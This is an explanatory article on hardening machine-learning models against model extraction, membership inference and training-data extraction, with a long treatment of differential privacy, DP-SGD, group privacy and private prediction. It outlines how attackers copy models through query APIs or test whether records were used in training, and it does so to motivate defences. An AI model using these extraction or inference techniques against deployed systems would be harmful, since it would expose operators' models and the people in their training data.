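# Hardening AI models against attacks that reveal their decision logic or training data

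## What is being protected, from whom, and by what means

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit a collection of examples. Many organisations let outsiders use a model without sharing the weights. The user sends an input (a query) through a website or a programming interface (an API) and receives an answer. Each answer reveals a little about the model, and someone who collects enough of them can sometimes reconstruct how it makes decisions or work out which examples it was trained on. Hardening is any change to a model, its training or its interface that makes protected facts about the model harder to learn by probing.

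Hardening protects both how a model makes decisions and what its training data contained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates model privacy attacks from data privacy attacks. "Privacy" is an odd word for the former, since the company loses something closer to a trade secret. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, acknowledges this but covers both, partly because attackers can use a copy of a model to attack the original's training data.

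Protecting training data does not necessarily protect the model. Differential privacy (DP) protects training records through a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any output only slightly. Vassilev and colleagues note that DP provides no guarantee against someone copying the model.

### Who wants the secrets

A competitor wants the decision logic to avoid the expense of building it, and a customer wants it to avoid paying for every query. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service, as stand-ins for a victim's, and then attacked them from outside. They copied one model in 70 seconds using 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

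Other people copy a model to prepare for another attack. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. A fraudster with a private copy of a bank's fraud filter can test variations of a transaction on it until one passes, without the bank seeing the failed attempts.

The people who seek information about training data often differ from those who target a model's decision logic. Some want personal details such as a phone number or an address, but learning whether someone's record was included can be enough. If a model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record is among them discloses the diagnosis. An author may want to find out whether a company trained a model on a particular book, and to convince a judge of it. Zhang, Das and colleagues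 (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, call this a training data proof. The author has a legitimate grievance but uses much the same techniques as someone seeking private information, so a defence that protects patients can also protect a company from claims by people whose work it used.

### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "fraud" and "legitimate". Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's output changes from one class to another. If a bank's model flags transfers above £900 from new accounts and allows smaller ones, the boundary for those accounts is at £900.

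Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or building a working copy of it, from its answers to queries. A rival who sends the bank's model thousands of sample transactions and trains a lookalike on the verdicts has extracted it. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish copies that are accurate, meaning that they get the right answer, from copies with high fidelity, which give the same answer as the original, mistakes included. The competitor mostly needs accuracy, while the fraudster is looking for the original's mistakes and so needs fidelity. Nobody can recover the exact weights of a common type of neural network from its answers alone, because many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. (Double the numbers going into one unit, halve those coming out, and no query will show the difference.)

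With large language models too, an attack can do well on one of the two goals and poorly on the other. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of copying a model. The copy made by one method, Model Leeching, averaged 61.05% on six tests of ability, within a tenth of a point of the best copy, but its wording resembled the original's less than any other copy's did.

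Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a company might distil its own large model into a small one for phones. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence for classifiers, notes that the same process becomes model extraction when an outsider does it through an API. The difference is permission, which was also at issue in the disputes over the 2026 copying campaigns against deployed language models.

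Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. For example, an insurer who holds a customer's medical file might test whether a clinic's model was trained on it. The simplest method uses the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on the file suggests that it was among them. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that average accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks, because an attack can do better than chance overall without identifying anyone confidently. They proposed measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of training records an attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share, such as 0.1%,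 of records that were not in the training data.

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training examples, such as a stranger's email signature, as opposed to general patterns. Training data extraction is getting a model to output text or images from its training data, for instance by typing the opening of a news article and receiving the rest word for word. A model can also produce text that matches its training data without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a language model complete the last ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced endings it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training data, because short text is predictable.

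For one model tested on books, a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model's probability of generating it was as low as about 10<sup>-27</sup>, far too low for anyone to obtain the passage by prompting repeatedly. A model can therefore memorise text that no one can practically extract, so a failed extraction does not show that the text was absent from the training data.

Model inversion means reconstructing typical or actual inputs from a model, such as a recognisable face from a face-recognition system that returns only names and scores. Papers use the term inconsistently. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, lists some that apply it to guessing one hidden attribute of a person and others that include membership inference. The term is more useful when limited to reconstruction.

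One of these attacks can make another easier. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe how a copied model enables inversion and recovery of training data. Membership inference also helps attackers extract training data, because they can generate a lot of text and keep whatever the membership test flags.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers learn the most from full access to a model's weights. Security researchers call this white-box access, though the term often implies knowledge of the training procedure and data as well. An API that returns probability scores, such as "fraud, 0.93", reveals less, and one that returns only labels ("fraud") or plain text reveals less still. Black-box access means access without the weights, and grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

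An attacker can need many more queries to recover a model from labels than from exact scores. A logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, computes its score from a weighted sum of the input's features. Each exact score gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries normally suffice to solve for all of them. When Tramèr and colleagues used only labels, on several types of model, they needed up to 100 times as many queries. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), a study of membership inference, observes that many commercial language-model services return less than full scores. Among services that return only text, some show the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working towards its answer, and others hide it or show a summary.

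Researchers disagree about how much the weights help an attacker who already has the model's scores, at least for membership inference. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) derived, under certain assumptions, that the best possible attack depends on the model only through the loss, so the weights add nothing. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that this fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, and built an attack that exploits the weights. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still holds that black-box attacks are nearly as effective. The two later papers could both be right in practice, since a black-box attack can come close to the optimum without reaching it. But before publishing weights, it is safer to assume that they reveal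 more than an API would.

Publishing a model's weights also disables the defences that run on the operator's server, such as query limits, account suspension and altered outputs. Anyone who downloads the model can query it without limit and read every score at full precision. The decision logic is then no longer secret, and only the training data remains to protect.

Changes made in training still protect that data, because they shaped the weights. For differential privacy, this follows from the post-processing property, which means that no computation on the protected result can weaken the guarantee. Nor can anyone recover a record that the developer deleted before training, unless a near-copy stayed in. Training a model to refuse to recite its data is weaker, because the weights still contain the data and anyone who holds them can train the refusal away.

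### Where defences act

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups defences by whether they protect the model, the data or the prompts. Grouping them by where they act instead makes it immediately clear whether they still work after the weights are published.

| Where it acts | Examples | What it mainly protects | Once the weights are public |
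|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Deleting sensitive or duplicate records before training | Training data | Still works |
| Training algorithm | DP-SGD; other changes to how the model learns | Training data | Still works |
| Output | Labels without scores; rounded, randomised or reworded answers; hidden reasoning traces | Both secrets | No effect |
| Account | Query limits; detection of probing; identity checks; bans | Mostly decision logic | No effect |

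DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy (DP), limits each example's influence on every update and adds random noise. Output perturbation means rounding, truncating, randomising or rewording a model's answers so that they reveal less. A query limit caps how many requests an account or user may send in a given period.

Account-level detection has to analyze traffic in bulk. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in a copying attempt can look ordinary, and suspicion builds up only over many requests. *Caliber* (2026) argues that even then, the detector can only decide whether to cut off the account. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and detection.

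Watermarks don't fit neatly into the table. The operator hides a statistical signal in the model's answers, hoping that a student model trained on them will inherit the signal and so reveal its origin. *DistillGuard* (2026) classifies this as detecting distillation rather than preventing it. The copy already exists by the time the operator finds the signal, but the watermark is still useful to a company that intends to sue.

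### Why the attacker must know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) required that the attack be built after the defence is completely specified, and rebuilt whenever the defence changes. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers read the papers and source code for thirteen published defences, looking for weaknesses the original tests had missed, and built attacks tailored to each defence.

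Withholding confidence scores completely stops the equation-solving attack on a logistic regression, so anyone who tested only that attack would have concluded that the problem was solved. Tramèr and colleagues then wrote attacks that need only the predicted labels, and for several types of model their copies matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs. Withholding scores made copying harder, which has some value, but did not prevent it.

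Defences for training data have also proved weaker than earlier tests suggested. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defences that had no formal proof of privacy. They adapted their attacks to each defence and targeted the most vulnerable records, and found that earlier tests had understated the leakage roughly tenfold.

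Researchers choose how much knowledge to give the attacker. Aerni and colleagues assume full knowledge of the defence mechanism. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adaptive attackers paraphrase the protected answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them, but they do not know the watermark's rules, its secret key or the detector's threshold. Surviving these tests is therefore a weaker result than surviving an attacker with full knowledge. Adapting can also have drawbacks for the attacker, and in these tests rewriting the answers made the copied models less faithful to the original.

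### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy (DP), for example, limits how well any membership inference attack can do, for every dataset and every record in it. But the proof applies only to the quantity it defines, and the guarantee can be too loose to mean much at the settings developers choose. Proofs that copying is hard may not apply to deployed models such as a bank's fraud filter. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks would take an impractical number of queries to copy exactly, but they constructed those networks for the proof.

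In a controlled experiment, the researchers train the model themselves, so they know which records went in, can retrain it with one left out, and can count how often an attack wrongly identifies a record as training data. A successful attack then proves that the model leaks, but a failed one doesn't rule out that another attack would succeed. Averages can also mislead. Aerni and colleagues describe a contrived defence that exposes one person completely yet passes the usual tests if the dataset is large enough.

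Studies of live systems examine the products people use, but the researchers seldom know what was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference cannot prove that such a system was trained on a disputed text, because outsiders cannot tell how the model would have behaved without it. Comparing the disputed text with text written after the model's training ended does not help, because newer text differs in other ways, such as the events it mentions.

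Some kinds of evidence that a model was trained on a particular text are accepted as sound. One is long verbatim recitation, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. For another, a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it, and later checks how the model ranks that number against all the alternatives. If the model had never trained on the number, the probability of it ranking first would be at most one in a billion.

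Surveys and official guidance record what specialists believe and recommend, and they depend on the underlying proofs and experiments. A court ruling settles what the law requires based on the parties' evidence, which may include very little measurement. None of these sources can establish that a defence works, but they are directly relevant to whether an operator needs one. In their guidance, however, Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends too heavily on how a model is used.

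## The theory of differential privacy for training data

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of the procedure that trains a model. Suppose a hospital could train a model on all its patient records or on all but one patient's. A differentially private procedure is almost equally likely to produce any particular model in either case, so studying the finished model reveals very little about whether that patient's record was used. This requires randomness in training. If the same data always produced the same weights, an attacker who knew all the other records could train a model on them and check whether its weights matched the hospital's.

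### The definition

The version most developers use appears in Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data, such as one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

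Adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, plus a small allowance δ. The limit holds in both directions because the two datasets can swap places. The factor e<sup>ε</sup> grows exponentially, so modest-looking increases in ε can greatly weaken the guarantee. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

Abadi and colleagues describe δ as the probability that the plain ε guarantee breaks, and prefer it to be smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of records. This is because a contrived procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, even though it exposes someone's record every time.

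The guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how much computing power they have. It holds even if the attacker has the model's weights, knows exactly how training worked, and wrote every other record in the dataset.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

To publish a single number privately, such as a count of patients with a disease, a hospital can work out how much one patient could change the number and add random noise of roughly that size. This is hard to do with the weights of a neural network because nobody has a tight limit on how far one example can shift the final weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues therefore add the noise during training, where they can control each example's influence.

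Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats a small step many thousands of times. The computer picks a few examples and calculates a gradient for them, which is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights slightly the other way. DP-SGD modifies this step as follows:

1. Pick each of the N training examples independently with a small probability q, which gives a group of about L = qN examples.
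2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the group.
3. Clip the gradients: scale down any that is longer than a chosen limit C until its length is exactly C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by L and move the weights a little in the opposite direction.

Take a model with only two weights, currently 1.00 and 2.00, and a group of four examples. Let C = 1 and σ = 1, and let the learning rate, which sets the size of each move, be 0.1.

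| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.0) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0.0, 0.8) | 0.8 | (0.0, 0.8) |
| 4 | (6.0, 8.0) | 10.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.5, 1.2). If the random noise is (−0.7, 0.4), the total becomes (0.8, 1.6), and dividing by four gives (0.2, 0.4). The weights move to 0.98 and 1.96.

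Without clipping, the fourth example would have contributed (6.0, 8.0) to a total of (6.9, 8.4), and anyone watching the weights would have noticed it. After clipping, leaving it out changes the total by a length of 1, which is no more than the typical noise in each number. The noise is large here compared with the useful signal because there are only four examples. The noise has to hide only one example however large the group is, so it is smaller relative to the total in a larger group. Abadi and colleagues used groups of 600 in their experiments on handwritten digits.

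If the clipping limit C is too low, the clipped gradients can point in a quite different direction from the true ones, but raising C adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Clipping shrinks the gradients of the most unusual examples most, which is one reason private training can reduce accuracy on rare cases.

### Adding up the privacy loss

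Each training step leaks a little about the examples it uses, so the developer has to track the total privacy loss. For any outcome, the privacy loss for an example is the logarithm of how many times more likely that outcome is with the example than without it. The simplest method adds up the worst-case loss for every step, but this overestimates the total because the noise is fresh each time and the worst case rarely happens at every step. Selecting examples at random also lowers the total. If each example has a probability q = 0.01 of being selected at each step, it plays no part in about 99% of the steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

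Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, a more precise accounting method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10<sup>-5</sup>, it gave an ε of about 1.26 for 10,000 steps, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier method. For 40,000 steps, the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. The first figure only about doubles because ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps under the moments accountant.

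Better accounting gives a more accurate estimate of a model's privacy without making the model more private. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) applied several accounting methods to the same simple classifier and got an ε of 8,421 from basic addition and 10 from a modern analysis. A reported ε is therefore an upper limit on privacy loss, and comparing two models' values means little unless their developers used equally good accounting.

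The total privacy loss includes only what the developer counts. If a developer trains twenty private models with different settings and releases the best, the choice itself reveals something about the data. The developer can account for this by adding up the privacy loss from every attempt, though Abadi and colleagues point to a more careful analysis that gives a lower total when only the most accurate model matters. Their privacy proof also assumes that the program picks each example independently at every step, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and divided it into groups, so the proof describes a slightly different procedure from the one they ran. However, the usual analysis is cautious because it assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every step, when most attackers see only the final model.

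### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Consider an attacker who examines a model and declares either that a certain record was in the training data or that it wasn't. Let S be the set of all models for which the attacker would answer yes. If the record really was in the data, the probability that training produces a model in S is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

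true positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false positive rate + δ.

Erlingsson and colleagues take this result from earlier work on private statistics. The result applies to any attack because the argument does not depend on how the attacker decides.

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 7.39. An attacker who mislabels 1% of the records outside the training set as training records can therefore correctly identify at most about 7.4% of the training records. If the attacker mislabels only 0.1%, the limit falls to about 0.74%.

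The share of accusations that are correct also depends on how many of the people tested were in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, up to 88% of accusations could be right if half of those people were in the data, but at most about 7% could be if only one in a hundred were. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives the general formula for this limit and shows how δ weakens it. Because δ allows the privacy guarantee to fail in rare cases, an attacker who makes accusations only in extremely rare cases can be right nearly every time.

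The same ε protects a patient much less against an attacker who tolerates false positives. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a tight limit on the gap between the attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates, which is 76 percentage points for ε = 2. An attacker could in principle reach this limit by identifying 88% of members while mislabelling 12% of outsiders as members.

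The inequality can also be used to calculate a minimum ε from a successful attack. Erlingsson and colleagues' attack on the classifier with an ε of at most 10 identified 7.8% of training records at a 5% false positive rate. Ignoring sampling error, this rules out any ε below about 0.44. The true value could lie anywhere between 0.44 and 10, because the attack was simple and the upper limit has to cover the worst possible dataset.

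A single pair of ε and δ can also overstate the danger. Every DP-SGD model satisfies a range of pairs, with a larger ε for a smaller δ, and together they limit an attacker more than any one does. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a private image classifier whose published pair would allow an attacker to find up to 99.95% of members at a 10% false positive rate. The full range of pairs lowered that limit to 61%. They also found that a procedure with ε = 8 and δ = 10<sup>-9</sup> can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 and δ = 10<sup>-5</sup>.

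Their proposed remedy is to report one number, μ. With this guarantee, telling whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single random number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 9% of members. For the DP-SGD models they checked, μ captured almost all the information in the full range.

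### What repetition does

If the same text appears in three records, a guarantee with ε = 2 for one record becomes a guarantee with ε = 6 for the text. Removing one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e<sup>ε</sup>, so removing all three can change it by a factor of up to e<sup>3ε</sup>. DP researchers call this group privacy. DP-SGD behaves this way because it clips each copy's gradient separately, so three copies can push the weights three times as far as one.

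δ rises too. Three copies at ε = 2 multiply it by about 63, according to the formula in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020). This is harmless if δ started at 10<sup>-10</sup> but less so if it started at 10<sup>-5</sup>.

At ε = 6, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 403, so at a 1% false positive rate the inequality limits the true positive rate to 403%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models for which the attacker answers no gives a second limit, 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup>(1 − δ − false positive rate), but this is still 99.8%. The table shows the lower of the two limits, ignoring δ.

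| Copies of the text | Effective ε | Most members found at 1% false positives | Most members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With three copies, there is still some protection against an attacker who needs to be very sure, but with four there is practically none. These are upper limits, and a real attack might achieve far less. But once the limit is near 100%, the proof no longer gives the operator any reason to expect the attack to fall short of it.

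A more careful analysis helps only partly. The general rule for groups applies to any private procedure, so it ignores the details of DP-SGD. It also requires the developer to calculate the single-record guarantee at a much smaller δ, which can make the software fail. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, reports that for one ordinary training run a widely used Google tool gave an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. Ganesh's method avoids this problem by calculating the group guarantee directly. In an example with groups of 16 in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024), the privacy budget ran out in fewer than 100 training steps under the general rule, while a direct analysis allowed more than 1,000.

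But no analysis can stop protection from weakening as a record is repeated. At the same δ, Ganesh uses the single-record ε multiplied by the number of copies as a minimum for the true group value. Similarly, on the μ scale, *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves a rule for groups that cannot be improved in general. For bell curves, the rule multiplies μ by the number of copies. At μ = 1 and a 1% false positive rate, going from one copy to three raises the limit on the true positive rate from 9% to 75%. Deleting duplicates before training avoids this loss of protection.

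### The unit of privacy

The definition compares datasets that differ in one unit, and the developer decides what a unit is. Abadi and colleagues used one labelled image. If the unit is a record, a patient who contributes only one record gets the full guarantee, but a patient with forty records gets only the weaker guarantee for a group of forty.

For language models the choice is less obvious, because training software cuts text into pieces of fixed length. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model trained with ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software could pack several short documents into one sequence or split a long one across many. It also drew some documents more than once, up to seven times. The guarantee treats identical sequences as separate units, so a short document that occupies seven sequences has an effective ε of up to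 14. A phone number that appears in a single sequence is strongly protected, but the proof may not establish any protection for one that a person put at the bottom of a hundred forum posts.

A developer can instead choose the person as the unit, by grouping each person's data and clipping the group's combined influence. This protects what people usually care about, but it requires more noise for the same ε when people contribute a lot of data. The developer also has to know who wrote what. A phone company can group text messages by account, but nobody can reliably group text collected from the web by author, because people use several names and quote one another.

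The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used DP. Many developers take a model that somebody else trained on web text and fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller, private dataset. Sinha and colleagues warn that if only the fine-tuning uses DP, the web text remains exposed, and calling the model "private" gives a false sense of security. So a statement such as "trained with ε = 2" is incomplete without the unit and the dataset it refers to.

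### Limits on reconstructing records

An attacker may want to recover a training record's contents, not just learn whether the record was used. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct it. The paper shows that the attacker can recover the missing record exactly from an undefended logistic regression fitted in the standard way to minimum loss. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero (apart from a known correction in some versions), so the attacker can calculate the missing record's gradient from the others and solve for the record. The attack does not depend on overfitting, so a model that performs well on new data can still be vulnerable.

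DP limits this attacker in a way that depends on how well they could have guessed without the model. Let κ be the success rate of the best blind guess. For a procedure with plain ε-DP (δ = 0), Balle and colleagues prove that

probability of a successful reconstruction ≤ κ × e<sup>ε</sup>.

To see why, we can imagine replacing the target's record with a fixed stand-in before training. The model then contains nothing about the target, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most κ. Putting the real record back can raise that probability by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. A nonzero δ adds δ to the limit.

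A large ε can therefore be adequate against reconstruction even when it is nearly useless against membership inference. For a random nine-digit number, the chance κ of a correct blind guess is one in a billion, and at ε = 8 the limit on reconstruction is about three in a million. For a random four-digit PIN, the limit is 30%. The formula guarantees no protection for a yes-or-no fact, such as a medical test result, because a blind guess is already right at least half the time. When Balle and colleagues tested their own reconstruction attack on models trained with differential privacy on images of digits, large values of ε stopped it with almost no loss of accuracy.

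Estimating κ is difficult. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that a reconstruction limit can mean little on its own, because it depends heavily on the data and on what counts as success. For example, a stranger's home address is hard to guess unless the attacker already knows the street. An operator who relies on a large ε is assuming that attackers know little, and can't check this assumption by studying the model.

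Balle and colleagues also prove a converse result, that a procedure must be differentially private if it prevents exact reconstruction strongly enough even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to any two candidates. This is because reconstruction with two candidates left is hardly different from membership inference.

### Private prediction

DP-SGD protects the data even from someone who holds the weights. An operator who keeps the weights on a server can instead use private prediction, which adds the noise to the model's answers. Training can then proceed normally, but every answer uses up some of the privacy budget.

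The approach goes back to PATE, a method from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). The operator divides the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on each query, the operator adds random noise to the vote counts, and the class with the highest noisy count is the answer. Each record influences only one teacher, and so only one vote. If 230 of 250 teachers agree, changing one vote makes almost no difference, and moderate noise is unlikely to change the result.

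Privacy loss adds up with each answer. Suppose the noise typically changes each count by about 20 votes, which gives an ε of 0.1 per answer. With δ = 10<sup>-5</sup>, the formula in the PATE paper gives a total ε of about 5.8 after 100 answers and about 25 after 1,000. PATE limits the total by using a limited number of noisy answers to label public data and training a student model on that data. The student can then answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss, because it never uses the private data directly.

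Language models use up the budget much faster, since every token they generate is a separate release and a single reply can contain hundreds. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) try to avoid this in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* with a different kind of guarantee, PAC privacy (after "probably approximately correct"). They drew 128 overlapping subsets from a corpus of 2,064 records, with each record in exactly half of them, and fine-tuned a small language model on each subset. One subset is secretly chosen at random as the "real" one. For each token, all 128 models vote, and the system adds noise to the vote of the model trained on the real subset, according to how much the models disagree. When they are unanimous, as they were for 83% of tokens in one test, it adds none.

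The guarantee limits the mutual information between the secret and the output, which is how much the output reveals on average about which selection is real. At the strictest setting, after a million tokens, an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the real selection is at most 51.08%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The system kept 74% of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared it with PMixED, a private-prediction method with a DP guarantee, with both set to the same limit on membership inference. Their system kept 98% of the gain that its own models achieved without noise, and PMixED kept at most 56%.

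These figures favor PAC privacy, but it offers a different kind of guarantee, and Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani acknowledge that DP's is stronger. DP holds for every dataset, whereas the PAC guarantee assumes that the real selection was drawn at random from the 128. It also assumes that the attacker already knows the entire corpus, so it hides which half of the records the real model used, but not whether a patient was in the clinic's corpus at all. And because mutual information is an average, a system that revealed its secret completely in about one of every 20,000 runs of a million tokens each, and revealed nothing in the others, would satisfy the same limit.

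One experiment shows that this guarantee does little to control what text the system produces. Every model whose selection contained a certain planted string was forced to produce it. With enough noise, the output no longer revealed whether the real selection contained the string, but the system still produced the string about half the time in either case. This happened because the models trained on the string had made it a candidate, and the noise made the choice between candidates close to random. An operator would need a separate defence to stop a model from reciting private text.

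Private prediction is also slower to run than a single model. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's system took five times as long per token. The operator must keep the weights of all the voting models secret, because those models trained on the private records without any protection. PATE's student is safe to publish, but a leak of its teachers' weights would expose the records they trained on.

### What differential privacy leaves unprotected

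DP doesn't hide facts that many records share. If a thousand employee emails mention a planned merger, removing any one leaves 999 others, so a model trained with DP can still learn about the merger and repeat it. DP allows this by design, because a model that couldn't learn what its records have in common would be useless. These shared facts can still be used to harm individuals. A model trained on medical records may learn that smokers have a high risk of lung cancer, and an insurer can apply this to a smoker whose records were never in the data. DP only ensures that including the smoker's record would make little difference to what the insurer learns.

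DP also does not stop anyone from copying the model. A logistic regression trained with DP-SGD has noisy weights, but they are fixed once training ends, so an attacker who receives exact scores can still solve for them. A DP guarantee for the training data holds for any number of queries, so it gives the operator no reason to limit them, even though someone copying the model learns more from each one. Adding noise to every answer may not prevent copying either. PATE's student learns its task entirely from noisy answers, and an outsider who collected the same answers could also train a student.

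## The theory of why hiding rare examples can cost accuracy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one training example can influence a model. This reduces accuracy little on common kinds of examples, because many similar ones teach the model the same thing. But if an example is the only one of its kind, limiting its influence also limits what the model can learn about that kind. Several theorems give a minimum for the resulting loss of accuracy that holds no matter how the developer designs the training.

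### Why an accurate learner memorises single cases

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 past patients to choose between two treatments. Each condition has one correct treatment, and knowing it for one condition doesn't help with any other. Four common conditions account for 60% of patients. Another 20% have one of 200 uncommon conditions, each affecting one patient in 1,000. The last 20% have one of 200,000 very rare conditions, each affecting one patient in a million.

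On average, about 273 conditions appear exactly once in the training data. The table shows what happens if the learner ignores these cases and guesses the treatment, getting it wrong half the time.

| Conditions | Number seen exactly once | Future patients who have one of them | Extra errors per 10,000 future patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Uncommon | 74 | 7.4% | 368 |
| Very rare | 200 | 0.02% | 1 |

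A learner that memorises every training case still gets about 13.7% of future patients wrong, because their conditions do not appear in its training data. If it ignores conditions that appear only once, the error rate rises to about 17.4%.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the 74 uncommon conditions. The learner could do without memorising the 200 very rare ones with almost no loss of accuracy, but it can't distinguish the two groups because every condition in both has appeared once. To avoid the 368 errors, it has to memorise all 274 records, including 200 patients' records that barely improve its accuracy.

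*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes this argument in general form. Photographs and text fall into many small subgroups, such as one bird species seen from one angle, and a large share of the data belongs to rare subgroups (the "long tail"). With *n* training examples, the single cases worth memorising come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/*n*, but the learner can't distinguish them from much rarer outliers. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the model gives an example's label after training on all the data, minus the probability when that example is left out. For a single case in the hospital's data, this is 100% minus 50%.

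Feldman also estimated the loss of accuracy for a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

DP prevents a learner from fully memorising single cases. Without a patient's record, the hospital's model gets that patient's condition wrong half the time. Under the definition of DP, adding the record can reduce the probability of a wrong answer by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup> (ignoring δ), so the error rate on single cases is at least ½e<sup>−ε</sup>. For the hospital, this means at least 334 extra errors per 10,000 patients at ε = 0.1, 136 at ε = 1, 50 at ε = 2 and about 0.1 at ε = 8. If a model trained with ε =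 8 does much worse than this on rare cases, the clipping and noise in DP-SGD are more likely to be the cause than this limit.

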